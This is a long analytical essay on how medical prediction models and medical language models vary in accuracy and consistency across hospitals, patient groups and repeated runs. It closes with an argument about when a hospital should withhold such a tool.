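The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUCs were in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But the sites still differed considerably, even after local tuning. Alerting at a score of 30 would catch more than 60% of sepsis cases at Emory and fewer than 60% at Michigan. The site with the best AUC did not have the most reliable alerts, because sepsis was rarest there.

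The figures also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour of care if the patient had no blood count yet. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory, so the model's usefulness differs more between these hospitals than the AUCs suggest.

The new version made fewer errors than the old one at all four sites, but whether it varies less between them depends on how we measure variation. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, a gap of 0.19, compared with a gap of 0.10 for the new version. But AUCs have less room to differ as they approach 1, so we can also compare the share of patient pairs that each version ranks wrongly, which is 1 minus the AUC. This share was 35% at the worst site and 16% at the best for the old version, and 18% and 8% for the new one. For both versions, the worst site's share was about 2.2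 times the best site's, so the relative difference between sites did not shrink.

Four hospitals are too few to predict the AUC at a fifth with useful precision, because they give only a rough estimate of how much hospitals in general differ. The standard deviation of the four AUCs is about 0.05, but with a *t* value of 4.3, the prediction interval would run from 0.65 to above 1, the maximum possible AUC.

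### How the mix of patients changes the AUC

Wong and colleagues note that the model did worse at the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals, where patients stayed longer and developed sepsis later. They think it is better at detecting sepsis that begins before the patient arrives. The way the AUC is calculated may also explain part of the difference. At Emory and MetroHealth the median stay was about five hours, so many of the patients must have been brief emergency visitors. A model can easily rank someone with a minor injury below someone with sepsis, so it can have a high AUC at a hospital with many such visitors even if it performs poorly on admitted patients.

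Figures in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The team tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine Boston-area hospitals. The overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases, the AUC was 0.75. The AUC was 0.95 for patients whom triage staff judged less urgent and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care.

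Differences between patient groups can be as large as differences between hospitals. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied three other Boston-area hospitals that used the second version of the model without local tuning. They found an AUC of 0.86, but only 0.75 for patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. At a threshold of 25, specificity was 99% for patients under 34 but 68% for those over 69, so about a third of the older patients without sepsis would have set off an alert.

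As with the first version, the results for the second depend on what researchers count. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions of sepsis to the same patients and scores, and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That range is nearly as wide as the one across Wong and colleagues' four sites. Tuttle and colleagues got their AUC of 0.86 by taking each patient's highest score, as most studies do. When they checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62. They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance because it uses the last eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it and the whole stay for everyone else. Patients without sepsis usually leave sooner, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm. A hospital comparing its AUC with a published one needs to check that both were calculated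 the same way.

### Brain scans, eye photographs and drug trials

The accuracy of a commercial program that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans also depends on the mix of patients. *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues, 2025) examined how its results varied with the type of bleed and the patient's background. The full study covered 101,944 scans from 17 hospitals in one health system, according to Willemink's *Real‑world validation still matters for imaging AI*. Specificity was 97.6%. Sensitivity was much lower for bleeds that were small, older or confined to one compartment of the head, and it was only 72.2% for outpatients. The study checked the program against labels that a language model had extracted from radiologists' reports, so a bleed that the radiologist missed would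 count as absent.

Such a program's overall sensitivity can vary between hospitals even if its sensitivity for each type of patient is the same everywhere. In a hypothetical example, a program finds 92% of bleeds in emergency patients and 72% in outpatients. Its overall sensitivity would be 90% at a hospital where outpatients have a tenth of the bleeds, and 82% where they have half. A buyer who knew the figures for both groups could predict this difference from the hospital's own patient numbers.

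Reviews of bleed detection disagree about how well results carry over to new settings. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025) combines 45 studies and finds that sensitivity is 7.0% to 8.1% lower in clinical use than on benchmark data. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026) reports pooled sensitivity and specificity of about 95%, almost the same on private and public datasets, and interprets this as robustness. But the two groups of datasets can have similar averages even if results vary widely within each, so the second review does not show that hospitals differ little.

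Products for the same task can also perform differently at the same clinics. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee et al., 2021) compared seven programs on eye photographs of nearly 24,000 US veterans from Seattle and Atlanta. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The products are now at least five years old, so the figures don't show how current ones perform, but they do show that a hospital could not assume that any two retinal screening programs would perform about equally well.

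*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud et al., 2024) reports a more extreme case from psychiatry. It used data from several trials of antipsychotic drugs to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. The models predicted well within the trial they were trained on but did no better than chance in the others. Training on several trials together did not improve predictions for a trial left out of the training data. Average performance in a new trial was so poor that the variation around it hardly matters.

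### A prediction interval for heart-valve models

Few reviews of medical models calculate a prediction interval, but Alizadehasl and colleagues calculated one for models that predict death after a valve replacement. Their pooled AUC from 20 results was 0.791, with a confidence interval of 0.732 to 0.840 and a prediction interval of 0.480 to 0.940.

The prediction interval was calculated on the log-odds scale, ln[AUC / (1 − AUC)], which keeps it from going above an AUC of 1. On that scale the average is 1.33, *τ* is 0.65, the standard error is about 0.16 and *t* is 2.10, so the interval is 1.33 ± 1.41, or −0.08 to 2.74. Converted back into AUCs, the interval is 0.48 to 0.94. The paper uses a related method to estimate a 46.5% chance that the AUC in a new setting will be at least 0.80.

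The prediction interval for the valve results is wider than the one for the nine hospitals, even though *I*² was lower, at 91.5% compared with the 99.7% that Patel and colleagues found for the first Epic sepsis model. The lower *I*² therefore doesn't mean that the valve results were more consistent.

The 20 results come from different models, so the interval does not show how much one tool's performance varies between hospitals. Some models predict death in hospital and others death years later, and some use information that becomes available only during or after the procedure. The studies also differ in quality, and the five with a high risk of bias had a pooled AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.747 for the rest. Among the nine models that predict death within about a year, the prediction interval was narrower, from 0.646 to 0.838. The full interval is a reasonable guide to the performance a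 hospital might see if it knows only that a product is "a machine-learning model for valve patients", but a hospital that has chosen a particular product needs results for that product.

The review gives both a development or internal result and an external result for the same model in only four cases. The external AUC was lower in all four, by 0.010 to 0.222. The fall can therefore be negligible or severe, but the cases involve different outcomes, including bleeding and heart failure, so they cannot show how large a fall to expect.

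### Where the spread is small

Some models perform similarly at different hospitals. Epic's deterioration index predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care unexpectedly. Patel and colleagues list an AUC of 0.83 for it at both Hurley Medical Center and the University of Michigan, although patients at Michigan deteriorated nearly twice as often. Its pooled AUC across 15 sets of patients was 0.79, compared with about 0.80 in Epic's own tests. An Epic model that predicts readmission had AUCs of 0.72, 0.72 and 0.76 at three Duke University hospitals.

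At Mass General Brigham, the second sepsis model had an AUC of 0.88 at the academic centres, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two smallest hospitals. These hospitals share a record system, and the model was trained on about 250,000 of the group's encounters. Individual hospitals of the same type could still differ, because these AUCs are averages for each type. When Dutta and colleagues used the definition of sepsis that US health authorities use for surveillance, the differences between the types were larger, with AUCs of 0.82, 0.87 and 0.89.

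### What separates wide spread from narrow

The deterioration index varied less between hospitals than the first sepsis model, which the same company made. At seven Yale New Haven hospitals, the index had AUCs from 0.72 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of about 0.04, compared with 0.07 for the sepsis model at its nine hospitals. One plausible reason is that hospitals record deaths and transfers to intensive care in much the same way, while the diagnosis of sepsis depends on which tests and treatments staff order. The sepsis model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so differences in prescribing could affect its scores as well as its labels.

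The remaining variation in the index's performance closely follows the mix of patients. Its AUC was highest at the hospital where 1.3% of patients went to intensive care and lowest at the one where 5.5% did. Across the seven hospitals, the correlation between this rate and the AUC was −0.88. The sepsis results show the same pattern for referral hospitals, urgent cases and older patients. When most patients are seriously ill, those who will get worse look much like those who will not. The same effect lowered the AUC of the age-only model described earlier. But a difference in how often patients deteriorate does not always change the AUC, as the equal results at Hurley and Michigan show.

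Much of the spread in these studies may therefore arise because patients at some hospitals are harder to rank, and not because the model has learned something false about them. Doctors at those hospitals still get a less useful tool, but the cause of a low AUC affects whether a better model could help. If the patients are hard to rank, a different model might do no better, and the staff may find the same patients difficult too. A better model could do well with the same patients if the current one relies on a shortcut. Testing two models on the same patients helps to distinguish these cases. The first sepsis model ranked 35% of patient pairs wrongly at its worst site, while the second version ranked no more than 18% wrongly at any of the four sites. Nearly half of the first version's errors at its worst site, and perhaps more, were therefore avoidable.

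## Inconsistent answers from medical language models

Unlike a fixed risk score, a language model can give the same patient different advice on the same day.

### Where the differences come from

A language model writes its answer one word at a time. It computes a score *z_i* for every possible next word *i*, and the software then picks a word at random with probability

*P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / [sum of exp(z_j / T) over all words j]*

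*T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the next word will be either "migraine" (score 2) or "haemorrhage" (score 1). The software picks "migraine" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero it always picks the highest-scoring word. Each later word depends on those before it, so one early choice can change the whole answer. A temperature of zero removes this randomness, but it does not make the answer correct. If the patient has a haemorrhage, the model will pick "migraine" every time, compared with 73% of the time at a temperature of 1.

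The scores also depend on every word of the question, so a paraphrase, a spelling mistake or a medically irrelevant detail can change which answer is most likely. Leaving out a relevant detail can change it too, because a user who forgets to mention that a headache began suddenly is in effect describing a different illness.

The company that runs a chatbot can replace the underlying model without telling its users. Even if the new model is more accurate overall, it may give some users worse advice. For example, an update that raises the number of correct answers on 100 questions from 80 to 90 may have corrected 15 wrong answers and made 5 right answers wrong.

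### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

Two models can both answer 90% of questions correctly but differ in how their errors are distributed. Model A has a 90% chance of being right on every question, and its errors are independent. Model B is always right on the same 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 90% | 90% |
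| All five repeated answers are right | 59% | 90% |
| The majority of five answers is right | 99% | 90% |
| One of two answers is right and the other wrong | 18% | 0% |

A patient who asks either model A or model B a question once has a 10% risk of getting a wrong answer. A doctor who asks model A the same question five times will often notice that the answers disagree, and taking the majority answer removes nearly all the errors. Model B gives the same answer all five times, which looks reassuring even when the answer is wrong.

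More generally, let *a* be the average chance of a right answer and *v* the variance of that chance between questions. The probability that two repeated answers are both right is

*P(both right) = a² + v*

The result is 81% for model A, where *v* is zero, and 90% for model B, where *v* is 0.09. Accuracy gives only *a*, so a tester has to ask each question at least twice to learn anything about *v*. This inconsistency is the counterpart of the flip rate for retrained risk models, except that here a single fixed model gives different answers to the same question.

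### Worst-of-k scoring

HealthBench, the OpenAI test set of simulated health conversations, comes with a measure of this problem. The tester draws *k* answers to each question, keeps only the lowest score, and averages these over all questions:

*worst-of-k = average over questions of min(s_1, …, s_k)*

With *k* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and it can only stay level or fall as *k* grows. If the scores of repeated answers to a question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected fall is 5.6 points at *k* = 2, 11.6 at *k* = 5 and 17.7 at *k* = 16. A model that gives the same bad answer every time shows no fall, so the fall measures inconsistency and has to be read together with the average.

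*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance on HealthBench was a third lower, which would reduce a score of 60 to 40, even after the leading models had doubled their average scores within a year. Some of the drop may come from grading errors, because another language model grades the answers and the lowest scores are more likely to include those it marked too harshly. The choice of grader also affects scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) used a different model to grade answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and got scores 6.9 points above OpenAI's own on the full test and 11.6 points above on its hardest questions.

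For newer models, average scores are easier to find than worst-case scores. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2 on HealthBench Hard and 59.1 on HealthBench Professional, and gave Claude Opus 5 32.0 and 57.8. The scores include a penalty for long answers, which on HealthBench Hard is about 8 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. These averages don't show how far each model's worst answer falls below its typical one, so we cannot tell from them whether the drop of a third has shrunk.

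Some recent tests count dangerous answers separately, which is closer to what a patient needs to know. *WHBench* (2026) asked models about women's health, with three runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same average score, 67.1% and 66.8%, but 27.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers contained unsafe advice or left out something needed for safety, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's. In *NPCBench* (2026), which covers a cancer of the upper throat, GPT-5.1 had the highest average of the models tested but made a major error in 15 of 103 answers. The error rates alone don't show whether these errors recur on every run or only on some.

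### Repeated runs of the same question

*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well several models supported their claims with exact quotations, asking each model the same clinical questions three times with identical settings. The table shows the study's summary score.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 81.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.3% | 68.8% | 66.7% |
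| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.4% | 40.6% | 40.6% |

These three models ranked in the same order in every round, so one round is enough to choose between them. But a doctor cannot judge from one round how far to trust a particular answer, because many claims may gain or lose support between rounds without changing the total number supported.

A strong language model from late 2026 can still contradict itself when given the same prompt more than once. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) gives an example from October 2026, in which Claude Opus 5.5 answered the same prompt five times in one day. The model had to judge whether the documents for a glucose meter met a requirement about the number of meters and measurements in a study. One run concluded that they did and another that they did not, because the two relied on different studies in the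 same document. In the other three runs, the model answered that it could not tell. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their method, so it does not show how often such reversals happen, and judging paperwork is a different task from advising patients.

### Reworded questions

Rewording a question to check a model's answer can fail, because the model may give the same wrong answer each time. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2, a small Google model, on 200 medical examination questions, each in five prompt styles. On 77 questions, the model chose the same wrong option all five times. A user who tried all five versions of one of these questions would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

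Other results are less reassuring than they look, because a model's accuracy can stay the same while its individual answers change. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to similar prompts about children's hormone disorders and found that only one model's accuracy changed noticeably. The study used McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. If 20 questions moved in each direction, 40 answers would have changed, but the test would find no difference. The study also used the Stuart–Maxwell test, which compares how often the model chose each option overall, so it can also miss changes that cancel out.

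A false statement in the prompt can also mislead a model. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* describes a study in which nine models accepted medical misinformation in 32% of the original prompts. Results varied by model and by the source of the prompt. Several models failed to object to a discharge note that told patients with a bleeding gullet to drink cold milk.

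### Changing only the patient's race or sex

*Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, October 2026) describes a study of safety and trustworthiness by a team including Aidong Zhang of the University of Virginia. The team wrote MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions about fairness, privacy, resistance to manipulation, tolerance of unusual wording, and truthfulness, and tested 16 models on it. All the models did better on ordinary tests of medical knowledge than on MedGuard.

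The fairness questions were the most direct test of consistency. The researchers changed only the sex, race or ethnicity in a patient's history and asked each model to predict the risk of death or the cost of care. A model passed a question only if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, so about nine in ten models changed their prediction on a typical question.

Random word choice is unlikely to be the main cause. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found the same average of 0.11 for race with the temperature set to zero. Its 11 models included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5. The university's article does not name the 16 models in the published study, but the unchanged average suggests many of them are from the same period. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

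An unchanged prediction is not always correct. Women live longer than men on average, so a doctor could reasonably give a man and a woman with the same history different risks of death. MedGuard would count that difference as a failure. Patients usually write in everyday language, which medical examinations don't use. The effect of this wording is easier to interpret because the correct answer stays the same. GPT-4's accuracy dropped most when Yang and colleagues put the questions in Chinese or colloquial English, while spelling mistakes and Spanish made no significant difference.

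### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Medical language models can have very high average accuracy and still give inconsistent answers. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who discuss what to ask and which tests to order. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

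*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the hard cases work in an earlier version of the study. It uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with a summary of two or three sentences. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", holds the full record and reveals a finding only when the system requests it. If the system orders a test that the original doctors never did, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. A third model judges whether the final diagnosis is close enough to the published one that treatment would be much the same.

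The cases cover a wide range of diseases, so the result is good evidence that the system has broad knowledge. A single accuracy figure cannot show whether the system would fail on the same cases if run again, but the earlier version contains a clue. One run of MAI-DxO, using OpenAI's o3 model, was right in 81.9% of cases. When the team pooled several independent runs and had a final panel choose the best diagnosis, accuracy rose to 85.5%. Pooling helps only if the runs sometimes disagree. But if every case had the same 81.9% chance of success on each run, a majority vote would be right in 91% of cases with three runs and 96% with five. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that most errors recur from run to run, as with model B. The comparison is rough, because the final panel does not simply count votes and the pooled runs together ordered more tests.

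The simulation also removes two sources of variation. Every run starts from the same carefully written summary, and the gatekeeper answers any specific question clearly and from the full record. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and describe the same pain in different words. None of the 304 patients turned out to be healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in someone who has none. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) points out that the system's results also depend strongly on the model inside it. In the earlier version, GPT-4o without the panel was right in 49.3% of cases and o3 in 78.6%.

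The benchmark results for Microsoft's AI diagnostic system do not show whether patients would fare better with it, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where it can compare the system's recommendations with doctors' recommendations.

### Members of the public using a chatbot

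*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens when real people supply the information. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their own choice, usually a search engine or a health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and to a language model playing the patient.

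| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a model were better at naming conditions than people who had one, and about as good at choosing the level of care. The often-quoted gap between 95% for models alone and 35% for people using them applies only to naming conditions. The models alone did much worse at choosing the level of care, which probably matters more to someone deciding whether to go to hospital.

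Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, far less often than when they had the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Users then lost much of what the models had told them. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions in users' final answers. Users were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

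Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The other had written of a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room. Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, said that nobody knows why such small changes had so large an effect. However, each message received only one reply, so the difference could equally have come from randomness in the model's choice of words. Sending each message 20 times would help to separate the two explanations. If one message nearly always got the right advice and the other hardly ever did, the wording would be the cause. Similar results for both, such as the right advice about half the time, would suggest chance.

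The results with simulated patients suggest that these models mostly repeat their errors when the description stays much the same. Each of the three models went through each of the ten scenarios ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patient chose the right level of care either every time or never. If each attempt had had a 57% chance of success, we would expect that in almost none of them. Real participants varied far more within each scenario, and the simulated results were a poor guide to theirs. A developer who tests only with simulated patients could conclude that a chatbot is very consistent and miss most of the variation its users will cause.

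Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models are now several generations old. The researchers describe their results as a lower bound on performance and say it is unclear whether better models would help real users more. Greater medical knowledge alone could not close much of the gap in naming conditions, because the models could already name the right condition 95% of the time. Newer models would have to be better at asking for missing symptoms and at making the most important advice hard to overlook, and testing this would require another trial with real people.

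An independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, raises similar concerns. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published it in February 2026, a month after the service launched. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that the tool may fail to direct users to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. The tool's suicide warnings were "inverted relative to clinical risk", in words quoted by DHInsights. They appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when someone described how they intended to hurt themselves. Because this pattern is systematic, asking the same question again would not reveal it.

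According to Medical Economics, OpenAI replied that people normally use the tool in a conversation, where they can answer follow-up questions, while the researchers had judged it on a single prompt. The objection is fair, but participants in the 2024 trial could converse for as long as they liked, and many still left out important symptoms. OpenAI added that it was still improving the model before a wider release. The February results may therefore not apply to the current version, and someone who found the tool reliable in February cannot assume that it still is.

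## The argument from variable performance to withholding a tool

A hospital might keep a tool out of high-stakes care because of the variation described so far, even if the tool's average results are good. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. A wrong prediction can cause a patient grave harm, and good results for other patients do not undo it.
2. Before a hospital lets a tool guide care, it therefore needs to know how the tool performs on its own patients.
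3. Results from other hospitals predict this poorly.
4. Staff often fail to notice when a tool goes wrong, and one fault can affect many patients in the same way.
5. Hospitals often lack enough local evidence to know how well a tool performs.

The conclusion is that a hospital in this position should not yet use the tool to guide care. This conclusion applies to one hospital at one time, and better evidence could overturn it.

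### Grave harm and expected benefit

Errors can cause grave harm, but so can withholding a tool. If a program would find cancers that doctors overlook, not using it harms the patients who have those cancers, and good results for other people do not undo that harm either. An opponent can therefore reply that a hospital should choose the option with the greatest expected benefit for its patients.

Net benefit, the measure used earlier for the German sepsis model, is one way to calculate this. It is the share of patients correctly flagged, minus a penalty for false alarms that depends on the decision threshold. At a threshold of 2%, for example, one missed case counts as much as 49 unnecessary treatments. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* advises researchers to choose the threshold before the analysis, in discussion with clinicians and patients. A tool is worth using only if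 it has a higher net benefit than the alternatives. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares a model with treating everyone and treating no one. A hospital would also want to compare the model with its doctors' unaided judgement.

Suppose a tool's gain over the best alternative follows a bell curve across hospitals, with a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 3. The gain is measured in extra patients correctly treated per 1,000, after the penalty for false alarms. Zero lies two-thirds of a standard deviation below the mean, so about 25% of hospitals would do worse with the tool than without it. Those hospitals would lose 1.8 on average, and the others would gain 3.3. If all hospitals had to make the same choice, using the tool everywhere would still be better than using it nowhere.

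This calculation assumes that equal gains and losses cancel out. A more cautious person might give losses extra weight, but in this example the average would be negative only if a loss counted more than five times as much as a gain.

Now suppose that each hospital could test the tool perfectly, at no cost, and decline it if the result was negative. The losses would become zeros, and the average gain would rise to

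*μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ) = 2 × 0.748 + 3 × 0.319 ≈ 2.45*

where *μ* is the mean, *σ* is the standard deviation, *Φ* is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and *φ* is the height of the curve there. The tool varies just as much between hospitals as before, but each hospital now knows whether it is one of those that benefit. With perfect testing, more variation would even help. If the standard deviation were 6, the average gain would be about 3.5, because hospitals would keep the larger gains and avoid the larger losses. The obstacle is therefore spread that a hospital cannot see in advance.

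Real tests are less informative. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) defines the expected gain from a study of a given size. If the test error in the example had a standard deviation of 3, the same as the spread between hospitals, the average gain would be about 2.2. A hospital would then do best to weight its own result and the overall average equally, and to decline the tool only if its test showed a loss of more than 2.

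Sadatsafavi and colleagues obtained similar numbers from real data. They used 500 American patients from the GUSTO-I trial to test a model that predicts death after a heart attack. At a threshold of 2%, using the model was better than treating everyone by 2 patients per 1,000, but there was a 24% chance that treating everyone was better. Knowing the truth would have added 0.5 per 1,000 to the expected gain. Their uncertainty came from the small sample, not from differences between hospitals, but it affects the decision in the same way.

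On these numbers, a hospital that cannot test the tool should use it, contrary to the argument's conclusion. Withholding the tool makes sense if its average gain is close to zero or negative, or if the hospital can soon find out how well it works there. Suppose a perfect test requires going without the tool for three months. The hospital forgoes an expected gain of 2 per 1,000 during the test and gains an extra 0.45 per 1,000 afterwards, so it takes about 13 months after the test to make up the loss. The test is worthwhile for a tool that will stay in use for years, but not for one that the vendor will replace within a year.

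### Whether a hospital needs its own results

Hospitals prescribe drugs without first running their own trials, but *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, by Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, gives a reason to require local results for software. Many models use "operational inputs", which reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as how ill the patient is. The paper argues that if a model for predicting readmission worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, that would need explaining, given how much patients, care and record-keeping differ. The kidney injury model's predictions depended on what time of day nurses ordered blood tests, which has no bearing on a drug's effect.

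The comparison with drugs is fairer for a model that uses only age and a few measurements of a tumour. Even then, as Youssef and colleagues point out, a prediction helps a patient only if staff act on it, and they may act differently at each hospital. A sepsis alert could be equally accurate at two hospitals but save lives only at the one where a nurse is free to respond. A hospital therefore needs to know something about its own patients and staff, but how much it needs to find out for itself depends on the tool.

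### When results from elsewhere are enough

A tool's accuracy at a new hospital can be hard to predict even when its usefulness is not. ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours introduced at the start, is the clearest example. *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* (Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues, 2025) combined studies that tested ADNEX and an older score, the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI), on the same patients. The table covers patients who had surgery at 26 centres, and its ranges are prediction intervals for a new centre.

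| | ADNEX | RMI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 93% (71% to 99%) | 61% (38% to 81%) |
| Specificity | 77% (46% to 92%) | 92% (75% to 98%) |
| Chance of being useful at a new centre | 96% | 15% |

A model is "useful" here if it does better than sending every patient, or none, to a cancer centre, when one missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary referrals. ADNEX's specificity at a new centre could be anywhere from 46% to 92%, but the model would almost certainly be useful there. The RMI misses so many cancers that it would probably do more harm than referring everyone. A hospital could therefore make a reasonable decision about either model without any data of its own.

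Local evidence matters more when the probability that a tool is useful is close to 50%. When the analysis also included patients whose doctors had decided against surgery, the RMI's chance of being useful was 58%, so results from elsewhere hardly help a hospital decide whether to use it. Most of the studies behind the 96% figure had a high risk of bias. None took place only at hospitals without a cancer centre, so the figure may not apply to a small general hospital.

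The third premise is therefore true of only some tools, including the first Epic sepsis model, whose AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Vendors would help buyers identify these tools by publishing the probability that a tool will be useful at a new hospital, as well as its average accuracy.

### Failures that staff do not notice

If doctors noticed as soon as a tool began to fail, a hospital could start using the tool and stop when it failed. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to judge 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers had told them that the system was 96% accurate, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings,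 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether anything had changed. Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the system's advice. Their unaided answers did not get worse, but many of these participants changed correct answers to match the system's wrong ones.

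A real tool would rarely fail so completely, and a doctor on a ward has other information about the patient. But the failure in the experiment was unusually easy to spot, because in the last ten recordings the picture of the sound did not match the sound. A smaller fault, such as a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, would be much harder for one doctor to notice. If a doctor saw ten patients with the disease in a year, the tool would miss about two of them instead of one.

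### Disagreement among clinicians

Doctors' performance also varies, and hospitals do not bar them from practice for that reason. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight expert pathologists to diagnose 792 suspicious skin lesions from eight German hospitals. All eight agreed on only 53.5% of the lesions. They all agreed on ten of the 73 melanomas that had not yet spread into deeper skin. The panel's diagnosis also differed from the original hospital's in 14.9% of cases.

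Radiologists disagree too. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 401,682 women screened for breast cancer in England between 2012 and 2014. Two readers examined each woman's mammograms without knowing the other's decision. They agreed on whether to recall 96% of the women for further tests, but mostly because few women need them. At least one reader wanted to recall 26,929 women, and both readers wanted to recall only 47% of these.

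If variable performance were enough to rule out a tool, it would also seem to rule out many pathologists and radiologists. Defenders of the argument reply that human errors are partly independent, so a second person can catch some of them. The English data support this. Among women with cancer, the first reader recalled 3,513 and the second recalled another 418 whom the first would have sent home, so second reading added 12% to the number of cancers flagged.

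The German data support the same conclusion. One hospital required two people to approve every melanoma diagnosis, and its diagnoses differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases. At the five other hospitals with enough cases to compare, the rate ranged from 17.5% to 19.3%. The double check may not be the only reason for the difference, because this hospital also used extra imaging and routinely stained doubtful samples for particular proteins.

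However, human errors are far from fully independent. In the English study, 43% of the women with cancer were recalled by neither reader, whereas independent errors would have given about 23%. Much of this overlap probably arose because the study also counted cancers found up to the next screening, usually three years later, and many of these may not have been visible on the first mammogram.

### Errors that coincide

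A single program used at many hospitals makes the same mistake on the same kind of scan at all of them. Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient with an unusual type of bleed, and one doctor in ten would miss it. About ten patients would go undiagnosed. If the hospitals instead rely on one program that has a one in ten chance of missing this type of bleed, the expected number is also ten, but the actual number is either 0 or 100. Correlated errors make the worst case much worse, and they mean that a patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may get the same wrong answer.

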